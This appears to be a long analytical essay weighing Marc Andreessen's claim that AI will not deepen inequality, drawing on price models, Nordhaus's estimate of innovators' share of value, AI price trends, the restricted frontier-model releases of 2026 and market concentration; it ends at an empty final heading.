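# Marc Andreessen's argument that AI will not deepen inequality because its owners profit by selling to everyone

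## What Andreessen argues

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist who co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape. He and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs AI companies. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he dismisses most of the common fears about AI, including the fear that it will make a few owners enormously rich and leave everyone else behind. Andreessen argues that the owners will earn the most by selling AI to the whole world, that the buyers will get most of the benefit, and that wealth will therefore not become concentrated at the top.

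Andreessen has a stake in the answer. The web page for 20VC's podcast interview *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital* (2026) lists OpenAI among his firm's investments and puts the money the firm manages at more than $90 billion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the essay came out, the interviewer raised the concern that investors tend to "talk their book", meaning that they praise whatever they own. Andreessen replied that he tries not to bring up specific companies. His stake is a good reason to check his reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning is wrong. He sets much the same standard in the essay, where he writes of people who campaign for AI regulation that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", though he goes on to impugn the motives of quite a few.

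### The question behind the argument

Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that Andreessen released the nearly 7,000-word essay on June 6. Of the five fears he addresses in it, Andreessen accepts only that AI will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the fears that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, or cause crippling inequality.

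Andreessen turns to inequality right after arguing that technology does not destroy jobs. He imagines an objection from a reader who is not persuaded. If AI does take all the jobs, won't its owners "reap all the economic rewards and regular people get nothing"? Andreessen accepts the premise for the sake of argument, so his answer has to work even if most people no longer earn a wage. That makes his argument much broader than one that AI is harmless to equality as long as everyone stays employed.

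Andreessen writes that if machines replaced all existing human labor, prices would fall to virtually zero and new industries would spring up to meet new demand. He estimated that US growth could in that case reach 100% a year, compared with 2.1% at the time (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen traces the fear that AI will deepen inequality to Karl Marx, who held, in Andreessen's summary, that the owners of the means of production would take all the wealth from the people who do the work. Andreessen says the flaw in this argument is that the owner of a technology gains nothing by keeping it to himself. This is a slightly odd reply, because the mill owners of Marx's time already sold their cloth to anyone who could pay, and Marx's complaint was about how owners and workers divided the proceeds. To answer it, Andreessen has to show how selling a product to everyone affects who ends up rich.

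### Two premises and a final step

His route there, in the essay a16z published, has three parts:

1. First premise: owners of a technology earn most by selling to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everyone has it. In Andreessen's words, it is in an owner's interest to "sell it to as many customers as possible", and the largest possible market is all 8 billion people on Earth.
2. Second premise: in a free market the buyers of a technology, not its makers, keep most of the value it creates. Customers, he writes, "capture most of the generated value".
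3. Final step: since both premises hold, AI will not deepen inequality. What happens is "the opposite of technology driving centralization of wealth".

Andreessen mostly defends the first premise. His main example is the plan Elon Musk published for Tesla in 2006, which was to build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, then use that money to build an even more affordable one. Andreessen argues that Musk would plainly not be richer if he sold cars only to rich people or made them only for himself. A new product may start with wealthy buyers or big companies, he says, but sellers then move down-market out of greed.

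Andreessen says that Musk carried out his plan for Tesla, "becoming the richest man in the world as a result", and he treats this key point as proof that selling widely pays. The example supports that claim well enough, but it weakens his conclusion that AI will not deepen inequality. In his leading case of a technology spreading to ordinary buyers, one owner came to hold more wealth than anyone else alive. A car can get cheaper for millions of people while the wealth gap between its maker and its buyers grows.

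After discussing Tesla, Andreessen lists technologies that he says everyone eventually got: cars, electricity, radio, computers, the Internet, mobile phones and search engines. He then turns to AI, which anyone with an internet connection could use for free in mid-2023 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot or Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). He calls these chatbots state of the art and says the companies gave them away because they are greedy and want the largest possible market.

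He offers much less support for the second premise, essentially one sentence about competition. He says AI companies, "assuming they have to function in a free market", will compete furiously to pass the value on to their customers. That condition matters a lot. A seller who wants more customers has a reason to cut a luxury price even without rivals, but once nearly everyone is a customer, only the threat of a cheaper competitor keeps the price falling. For example, a town's only water company might serve every household and still be able to charge far more than the water costs to supply, keeping much of the value for itself.

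Andreessen takes seriously the chance that the market will not be free, but he expects government to be the cause. Earlier in the essay he warns that companies use regulation to shut out competitors, and he cites the American banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 and grew much larger after Congress passed new banking rules. In the inequality passage he does not ask whether the AI market could shrink to a few sellers without help from regulators. A defender of the argument could also dismiss almost any bad result by saying afterwards that a market which concentrated wealth was never free, so anyone testing the argument has to decide beforehand what would count as a free market.

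He closes the passage by arguing that inequality is a real problem, but that it is caused by housing, education and health care, the sectors most resistant to new technology and where government does most to keep it out. He therefore sees the danger as society not allowing AI to reduce inequality. He gives no figures for this explanation, and it does not follow from either premise. Even if it is correct, AI could still deepen inequality, because expensive housing and highly profitable AI companies could each widen the gap between rich and poor.

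### Which inequality

People use "inequality" for at least three different gaps. Consumption inequality is the gap in what people use, as when one family heats the whole house in winter and another heats one room. Income inequality is the gap in what people receive each year, as between a nurse on $80,000 and a surgeon on $400,000. Wealth inequality is the gap in what people own, as between a landlord with three paid-off houses and a tenant with $500 in the bank. These gaps need not move together, and people with very different wealth, like the landlord and the tenant, may well use the same phone.

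Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $30 for an umbrella and gets one for $10 has a surplus of $20. If the umbrella cost the shop $8 to supply, the sale created $22 of value, and the buyer kept $20 of it, or about 91%. If a buyer values a product at *v* and pays *p*, and the seller spends *c* to supply it, the buyer's share of the value is (*v* − *p*) / (*v* − *c*). The second premise is, in effect, that this share is well above one half for AI.

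Labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Similarly, if a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and it pays its bakers $65 of that, its labor share is 65%. In these terms, Andreessen's imagined reader fears a labor share close to zero.

Andreessen never makes clear whether he means inequality of wealth or of consumption. He seems to mean wealth, since his imagined reader asks about "wealth inequality" and his final step denies a "centralization of wealth". But his evidence is about who has a car, a phone or a chatbot, which is consumption. The value that customers capture is mostly consumer surplus, which they can't save or use to pay rent. His closing remarks about housing, education and health care concern the price of necessities, which is also about consumption. The passage has real support as a claim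 about access to a product but very little as a claim about ownership, and the Musk example counts against the claim about ownership.

### The argument since 2023

That October, Andreessen (2023) quantified the second premise in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, using the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value. He concluded that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Fortune (2023) treated the manifesto as a sequel that took the June essay's themes to new extremes.

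Andreessen adds to the June essay's argument on inequality by linking cheaper products to income. When a price falls, he writes, everyone who buys the product gets more buying power, "which is the same as a raise in income". A worker who earns $40,000 and spends $2,000 a year on a product whose price halves has $1,000 more to spend, the equivalent of a 2.5% raise. This is a better answer to Marx than anything in the June essay, since it connects what owners sell to what workers can afford. But lower prices narrow the gap in buying power only if the cheaper products take up a larger share of poor households' budgets than of rich ones', and they widen it if the reverse is true. Andreessen does not address this. Lower prices also do little to help a worker who has lost the $40,000 income.

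The manifesto also contains his clearest picture of equality. He quotes the artist Andy Warhol's remark that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and that no amount of money buys a better one. "Same for the browser, the smartphone, the chatbot", Andreessen adds. This is equality of consumption only, and the President and the bum remain as unequal as before in everything else. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals".

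He kept to both premises as the market changed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download, an interviewer asked him who would win and lose. He answered, in the translation Coinlive published, that the winners were all the users and consumers. *How Marc Andreessen Actually Uses AI* (Andreessen and Halperin, 2025), a conversation from that November, is introduced with the figure that half a billion people can use the world's best AI on their phones. According to Briefly's *VC titan Marc Andreessen shares how to prompt AI like a pro*, he called AI probably "the most democratic" technology of all time because the very best AI is in apps that anybody can download.

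In January 2026 Andreessen explained why AI should spread so fast. a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026) gives the theme of the conversation as the collapsing cost of intelligence, and Wallstreetcn's *Shortages will eventually lead to surpluses* (2026) translates it at length. He argued that electricity needed wires and the Internet needed cables, phone masts and handsets, but some 5 billion people already have mobile broadband and can simply download AI. Prices should also keep falling, because a shortage of chips attracts so much investment that it ends in a glut. But he also praised AI companies for charging consumers $200 or $300 a month for their top plans, and said that many companies hold themselves back by pricing too low. This is hard to reconcile with Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke, since people who pay for the top plans get a better product.

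Andreessen restated the argument most fully in the 20VC interview of March 30, 2026, when the host, Harry Stebbings, asked whether he worried about wealth inequality. According to Versolexis's automatic transcript, he first disputed the premise, saying that for most of history a king or strongman owned everything and serfs and slaves owned nothing, so today's gaps are not the largest ever. He then described a choice between a society with faster growth, generally rising living standards and more inequality, and one with slower growth and less inequality. He said a country that wants to build AI and go to the moon will have a wide spread of outcomes.

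In his 2023 essay, Andreessen denied that AI would widen inequality. Here he accepts that the kind of society that builds AI will be more unequal, but argues that the growth is worth it. He was comparing countries, not predicting how AI itself will affect American fortunes. Still, someone worried about the concentration of wealth would find that he agrees with them more than he rebuts them.

A few minutes later he returned to Stebbings's question with the older argument. He said the best AI in the world is an app on a phone, although people assume that the rich and the big companies will get the best technology. The app may cost $20 a month, or $200 for heavy use, and he said the free versions are pretty good. By his count, more than a billion people already use AI, and 5 billion will within a few years.

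He also raised his figure for the buyers' share. The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus*, the firm's own page for the interview, highlights his claim that 99% of AI's value will go to its users. He said the makers of earlier technologies, such as the Internet and the smartphone, kept about 1% of the value, and that the users' share with AI might even be 99.9999%. He cannot have meant that last number literally, because if AI created $10 trillion of value a year, the whole industry would keep only $10 million. He conceded that nobody will ever fully add up these gains, and compared them to dark matter.

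## Whether profit leads AI companies to sell to everyone

Andreessen's first premise is that greed will lead AI companies to sell to everyone. But a seller can sometimes make the most profit by having fewer customers. If *p* is the price, *c* is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more AI answer) and *q* is the number of people who buy at that price, the profit is (*p* − *c*) × *q*. A price cut raises *q* but shrinks the margin on every sale, including sales to people who would have paid more.

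### One rich buyer and nine poor ones

Suppose one rich buyer would pay $100 for a product, nine poor buyers would pay $5 each, and the marginal cost is $1. At a price of $100, the seller makes one sale and earns $99. At $5, the seller makes ten sales and earns $4 on each, for a total of $40. So a greedy seller charges $100, and the nine poor buyers go without the product even though each would have paid five times its marginal cost.

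Selling to everyone becomes more profitable once there are 24 poor buyers, because a price of $5 then earns 25 × $4 = $100, just above the $99 from selling to the rich buyer alone. Andreessen could fairly reply that the world has far more than 24 poor people for every rich one. With 99 poor buyers, the low price would earn $400. But the result also depends on how much the poor can pay. If each of the 99 could afford only $1.50, selling to everyone would earn $50, and the seller would go back to serving only the rich buyer.

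All of this assumes one price for everyone. Under price discrimination, a seller charges different buyers different prices for the same or a similar product, as with free and paid tiers. Competition changes the result again, because rivals undercut each other until the price is close to the marginal cost. For the original ten buyers, the possible outcomes are:

| Pricing | Buyers served | Seller's profit | Rich buyer's surplus | Nine poor buyers' surplus |
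|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for everyone | 1 | $99 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 for everyone | 10 | $40 | $95 | $0 |
| $100 for the rich buyer, $5 for the poor | 10 | $135 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 for everyone (competition) | 10 | $0 | $99 | $36 |

Price discrimination is the strongest case for the first premise, because a seller who cares only about profit will still sell to all ten people. But each buyer pays exactly what the product is worth to them, so they gain nothing. Real sellers don't know exactly what each buyer would pay, so they always capture somewhat less. Under competition, the buyers get the whole $135, though $99 of it goes to the one who was already rich.

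### Medicines in unequal countries

For patented medicines, a high price can be more profitable than a low one. Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo (2009), in *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents*, calculated what a company with a monopoly on an HIV drug would charge in countries with different distributions of income. They assumed that patients buy the drug if it costs no more than 5% of their income, that HIV is equally common at every income level, and that making the drug costs almost nothing.

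In South Africa, where the richest tenth of the population received 58% of all income in 2000, the company would earn most by charging $1,481 a year. Only the richest tenth of patients could pay that, but those 550,000 people would bring in about $815 million. Cutting the price to $396 would double the number of patients but reduce revenue to $436 million. To reach everyone, the company would have to charge $18, which would reduce revenue to $99 million.

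In Norway, where income is distributed much more equally, the best price is $1,468, almost the same as in South Africa, but 80% of patients could afford it. In the United States, 60% could afford the best price of $1,267. These figures come from a model rather than sales records, and they depend heavily on the 5% rule. Still, Flynn and colleagues note that Brazil and Mexico, two very unequal countries, often pay more for patented drugs than Britain and Sweden do.

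This result is a problem for Andreessen's argument, because his premise that profit leads companies to sell to everyone holds best where incomes are already fairly equal. In a very unequal country, the pursuit of profit can lead a seller to ignore most of the population.

But AI differs from medicine in ways that help Andreessen's case. Flynn and colleagues note that drug companies struggle to charge rich and poor patients in the same country different prices, because people who qualify for the low price can pass the drug on to those who don't. A chatbot conversation is much harder to resell, so an AI company can offer a free version without losing most of its paying customers. Patents also keep a drug company's rivals out for years, whereas AI companies face competition from each other and from open-weight models. HIV drugs did become cheaper in poor countries, which Flynn and colleagues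 credit to activists and competition from generic versions.

### What has happened to AI prices

The evidence supports Andreessen on access to ordinary chatbots, because the price of any given level of ability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured this decline on six benchmarks and found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost 2.5 cents a year from now.

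The rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Epoch AI's data cover April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came near the end of that period, so they may not have lasted. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found the cost of correctly answering mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.23-fold on another.

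Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied the price per token, the word fragment by which AI companies bill customers. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the mid-priced class, or roughly 47% and 36% a year. These falls are much slower than the ones Epoch AI found, probably because the models within each class keep improving, so buyers get part of the benefit as better models and part as lower prices.

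Lower token prices don't always make a task cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer models owe much of their improvement to writing longer outputs, in which they reason step by step, and that this creates a lasting cost for users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls fast, and that Ord's argument rests on thin data. On this view, the newest abilities may be expensive at first, but not for long.

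Sellers can still charge a premium for the best models. In June 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. That was twice the price of its next most advanced model, according to Fortune (2026). An improved version released in September had the same base price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), though Anthropic charged 75% less for reusing text the model had already processed.

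The same price is also a much heavier burden for poor people than for rich people. A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year. Based on the incomes Flynn and colleagues used for South Africa in 2000, that is less than 1% of the average income in the richest tenth of people and about two thirds of the average income in the poorest tenth, who can therefore afford only the free version.

Part of the gap in use is therefore a delay. If the newest model does a job for $50 and the price of that ability falls tenfold a year, someone who can spend $5 waits one year and someone who can spend 50 cents waits two. By then the rich buyer has moved on to something better. A wait like this hardly mattered for cars or radios once everyone had one. It matters more for AI because AI improves a great deal in a year, especially when buyers compete with each other for jobs or customers.

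### The restricted models of 2026

A lower price only helps people if the product is for sale. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it would not sell to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic worried about what attackers could do with it. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards. It later extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries.

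On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted users.

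Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, on the grounds that hostile actors might get around the safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

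OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 model openly that June, but limited it to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a July 8 report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

By mid-July the US government was reportedly choosing customers for the most restricted models. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed Washington's approval for the partners who get early access. Quartz (2026) describes a new program, "Gold Eagle", that would give these decisions to a central government body. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was also keeping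 the most powerful models from allied countries. So although a billion people can use a chatbot, a foreign hospital or bank may be unable to buy the model that would best protect its computers.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some people want the two companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, rather than sell them to the public. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. One of these models, a research version of Claude, had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

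Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that catch dangerous requests (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He gave no end date for this pause. He separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model.

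### Selling an AI or using it

Andreessen's essay assumes that the owner of a technology gains nothing by keeping it. That is roughly true of cars, since a carmaker has little use for the ones it doesn't sell. But an AI can make other valuable things, so its owner may have a very profitable use for it. For example, a firm that has the only model able to predict share prices can make a fortune by trading. If it rents the model to every trader, they all buy the same shares at the same moment, the prices jump and the profit disappears, so the firm would do better to keep the model and trade.

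Even when a model is useful to everyone at once, its owner has a limited number of chips to run it on. While a chip is answering customers' questions, it can't do the owner's own work. A company that cares only about profit will sell an hour of computing if customers pay more than the company could gain by using that hour itself. As the model improves, both amounts rise, and the amount customers pay won't necessarily stay higher.

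An AI company's most valuable internal use for its models is probably building the next AI. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that this will increasingly lead companies to hold back their best models. A public release slows down research because it takes a lot of work on filters, interfaces, legal questions and skills such as designing slides, which the company's own researchers don't need. The revenue from today's models also looks small next to what a company might earn by being first to build an AI far more capable than people. Patel adds that a company may fear a public backlash if each release threatens more jobs, and that it can avoid this by working in secret.

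This is a forecast about incentives, and it doesn't show that any company has already withheld a model to make more money. There are good reasons to doubt it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that stopped selling would lose customers to a rival with a model nearly as good, along with income that could pay for more chips. It would also struggle to profit from its AI in every industry by itself, because it would have to learn banking, medicine and law. It would be simpler to sell to the banks, hospitals and law firms that already know their trades.

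But Mills mentions the possibility that companies keep their best models in-house and let outsiders benefit through products in areas such as science and mathematics. A company could then sell a new material or drug design to anyone who wants one while keeping the model that produced it. This would be consistent with Andreessen's claim that owners want customers, but the customers would never get the technology itself.

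### Whether greed or caution kept the models back

Andreessen's defenders can reply that safety concerns and government orders caused the restrictions of 2026, and that greed pushed companies to sell more widely. Events up to the autumn mostly support this. Altman wanted an open launch. Anthropic was selling a public version of its restricted model within nine weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission.

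The prices also suggest that Anthropic isn't restricting access in order to charge rich customers more. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up their free credits. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations could use that newer model for $8 and $40, less than the public had paid for Fable in September. The public version, Fable 5.2, is also an adequate substitute for most purposes. It scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

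This reply defends Andreessen's view of what sellers want, but not his conclusion that everyone will get the technology. A person without access is no better off if the company had good motives. Andreessen could blame the government for the events of June and July, since his essay warns about government interference, but he can't so easily blame it for a pause that Anthropic chose itself.

It's also hard to separate caution from self-interest when a company restricts sales more than its own use. Anthropic has limited its own use too. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But the public's wait has no fixed end. The risks differ, because a member of the public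 might ask for help with a weapon and an employee probably won't. Patel answers that if a model is too untrustworthy for the public, the company certainly shouldn't trust it to build its own successor.

He proposes barring companies from using a model to build the next one until the first has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Companies could still take the time to add safeguards before releasing it. A company that wanted to keep up in research would then have to release its best models, so even an owner who earned more by using an AI than by selling it would have a reason to sell.

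## Who keeps the value that AI creates

Selling AI to everyone doesn't guarantee that buyers gain much from it. In the example with one rich buyer and nine poor ones, a seller who charged each buyer the most they would pay served all ten people and kept all the value. Andreessen's second premise is that competition prevents this and buyers keep most of the value. His best evidence is the estimate he cited in October 2023 that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value.

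### How Nordhaus reached 2.2%

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, measured how much of the benefit of new technology stays with innovators and how much they pass on through lower prices. He counted only Schumpeterian profits, which are profits from innovation above the normal return on investment and risk. If a factory owner earns $12 million a year from a new process, and an ordinary investment of the same size and risk would have earned $10 million, the Schumpeterian profit is $2 million.

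Nordhaus starts with a single innovation. A product costs *C*₀ to make by the old method, and competition holds the price at that level. Someone then finds a way to make it for a lower cost, *C*₁, and charges

*P* = *C*₁ + *α*(*C*₀ − *C*₁)

where *α* is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps in the first year. Suppose a lamp costs $100 to make and a new machine cuts this to $80. If *α* is 7%, the new price is $81.40. The innovator makes $1.40 on each lamp and the buyer saves $18.60.

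The innovator's advantage then fades as patents expire, rivals copy the machine and better machines appear. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a rate *λ* of about 20% a year, so after *t* years the innovator's share is *α*e^(−*λt*). The $1.40 falls to about 52 cents after five years and 19 cents after ten, and the buyer gets the difference.

In a real economy, innovations keep arriving. If they cut costs by a fraction *h* each year, adding up what is left of the profit from all past innovations gives the core equation:

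*μ* = *αh* / (*λ* − *h*)

Here *μ* is Schumpeterian profit as a fraction of costs. It rises with faster innovation and falls with faster copying. With *α* at 7%, *λ* at 20% and *h* at 1%, innovators earn about 37 cents for every $100 of costs.

To estimate *α*, Nordhaus used US government data on nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He measured how much capital owners' income, relative to costs, rose when productivity grew faster. Eight versions of the calculation gave first-year shares of about 6% to 10%, and he took 7% as his central figure. He could not estimate the decay rate as reliably from these data, so he chose 20% to match research on how long companies renew their patents. He also tried to track profits from year to year, but the results made no sense, apparently because productivity and profits both rise and fall with the business cycle.

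Finally, Nordhaus compares the innovator's gains with the total gains over the whole life of an innovation. Society goes on saving money long after the innovator's share has faded. Assuming that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounting future profits by 10% a year, he concludes that innovators capture 2.2% of the total. His estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

### What the estimate leaves out

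Andreessen's 2% is a fair rounding of this result, but his later figures are not. The 1% he gives for the Internet and the smartphone is below Nordhaus's lowest estimate, and the one part in a million he suggested for AI is thousands of times smaller. There is some reason to expect a low figure for software because, as Nordhaus notes, information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. He gives the example of encyclopedias, which once took a massive investment and later became free online. But a company that sells answers from a model on its own computers doesn't give rivals anything they can simply copy.

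The 2.2% is also an average over the whole economy. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, contrasts weather forecasting, where anyone can use new knowledge, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large fraction of the gains. We can't infer from the average whether AI will be more like weather forecasting or pharmaceuticals.

Leaving out normal returns matters even more for inequality. Nordhaus estimates that Schumpeterian profits made up only 3.8% of corporate profits between 1948 and 2001, so his measure leaves out the other 96%. Someone who earns an ordinary 10% return on a $10 billion data center receives $1 billion a year, none of which counts as Schumpeterian profit. The study also treats buyers as a single group, so it doesn't show whether the gains go mostly to the rich or the poor.

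Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the stock bubble of the late 1990s on investors' mistaken belief that technology firms would keep most of the value they created. He calculated that if the firms could have kept 90% of that value, a $5.8 trillion rise in their shares would have been justified, which is close to the actual rise. If they kept 7%, the justified rise was only $410 billion. If AI companies keep as little as Andreessen says, investors in AI could be making the same mistake, unless the total value is so large that a tiny fraction is enough to make them rich.

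### A small share of $10 trillion

Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value a year and its owners keep 2.2%, or $220 billion. The remaining $9.78 trillion, if spread evenly, would give each of 8 billion people about $1,220. If 10,000 people own the AI companies in equal shares, each owner gets $22 million a year, about 18,000 times as much as each other person. Lowering the owners' share to Andreessen's 1% would still leave each owner with $10 million and would give each other person only about $15 more.

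An owner who saves the $22 million each year has $220 million after ten years, even without interest, while users can't save their consumer surplus. But someone who lives on $1,000 a year would more than double their standard of living with another $1,220 of useful services. Andreessen could therefore be right that buyers get nearly all the value and that AI narrows the gap in consumption, while the gap in wealth grows much larger.

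### Why AI may have few sellers

Nordhaus's result depends on rivals catching up, so it may not hold for AI if only a few companies can afford to compete. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that this could happen because training a frontier model costs a great deal, while each answer costs little. A company that spends $1 billion on a model has to recover $100 from each customer if it has 10 million customers, but only $10 if it has 100 million. A smaller rival with an equally good model must charge more or lose money. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a company can spread its costs over many industries.

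Training costs have risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew about threefold a year over 15 years. They also describe how established companies control other things that a newcomer needs:

- Chips: one estimate from February 2024 gave Nvidia 98% of the market for the graphics chips in data centers.
- Data: Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while many news sites block AI companies from collecting theirs.
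- Staff: newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leading companies.
- Distribution: Google and Microsoft have built AI into email and office programs that people already use.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies lost money competing fiercely until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. A company with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster, which could extend its lead. But they find that AI lacks one of the strongest forces behind those monopolies, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join ChatGPT. The market is also growing along with the cost of training, so it may support several companies.

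Competition among AI companies did increase. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least among companies that sell models.

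Competition is much weaker among the chipmakers that supply AI companies. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56 cents of every dollar of sales. Fierce competition among AI companies does not reduce these profits and may increase them, because each company needs more chips to keep up with the others.

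At that rate, Nvidia would earn about $260 billion a year, more than all the owners together receive in the $10 trillion illustration. For $260 billion to be 2.2% of the value of AI, AI would have to create almost $12 trillion a year. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's net income includes normal returns, and its customers are buying chips whose benefits will mostly come later. High profits also give other companies a reason to make chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all worked on chips of their own. But for now, a large part of the money in AI goes to Nvidia, which most chatbot users never pay directly.

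### What cheap and open models do to prices

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, limits what the seller of a better model can charge. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $50 a month to a small business and costs $5 to run, so the business gains $45 by using it. Suppose also that a frontier model is worth $80 a month to the same business and costs its seller $10 to supply. The seller can charge at most $35, because at any higher price the business would do better with the open-weight model. At that price, the business keeps $45 of the $70 of value that the frontier model creates, or 64%.

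Now suppose the frontier model improves and is worth $500 to the business, while the open-weight model stays the same. The seller can charge $455. The business still gains $45, but that is only 9% of the value. So the second premise depends on how well the cheap alternatives keep up with the best models.

Andreessen has evidence that competitors follow the leading AI companies closely. According to the a16z Show's summary of his appearance at a Cisco conference, Chinese models are two to three months behind the American leaders at a fraction of the cost, and a model from one Chinese company, Kimi, has 95% of the capability of Anthropic's Claude. Some competitors charge nothing. Korinek and Vipra describe how Meta let almost anyone download its Llama models for free, which did not threaten its main source of income, advertising. Models like these put downward pressure on the price of routine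 work, but probably not on the price of work that only the best models can do.

If rivals can copy a new ability within months, the innovator's advantage fades much faster than the 20% a year that Nordhaus assumed. With the same first-year share, AI companies would then keep less than 2.2% of the value over time. This is the best argument for Andreessen's smaller numbers, though it applies to models, not chips.

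### What users say AI is worth to them

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked each of roughly 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a single amount of money, chosen at random between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month per user. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months produced a surplus of $172 billion a year.

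The researchers compare this with the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on such tools in 2025. Even if all that revenue had been profit from Americans, users would have kept about 92% of the combined value. Collis had earlier calculated 93% for 2024. Nguyen updates the estimate on a web page, *What is generative AI worth?*, and puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly.

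These results support the second premise for consumer chatbots, but the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, where much of the money may be. The method may also exaggerate the surplus, because people often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Someone who uses AI at work might also demand a lot because colleagues would keep their access, even if everyone could give it up together without being worse off. But 12% of people refused even $500, and the researchers counted no value above that amount, so the true average could be higher.

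The gains are very uneven. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, which is under a tenth of the average amount users would require. Frequent users value AI far more than occasional ones, and people who use it for work value it more than those who don't. But the researchers found only a weak link between how much people value AI and their income, and no systematic link with a college education. So among people who already use AI, the benefits don't seem to go mainly to the rich.

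### Control over AI that everyone uses

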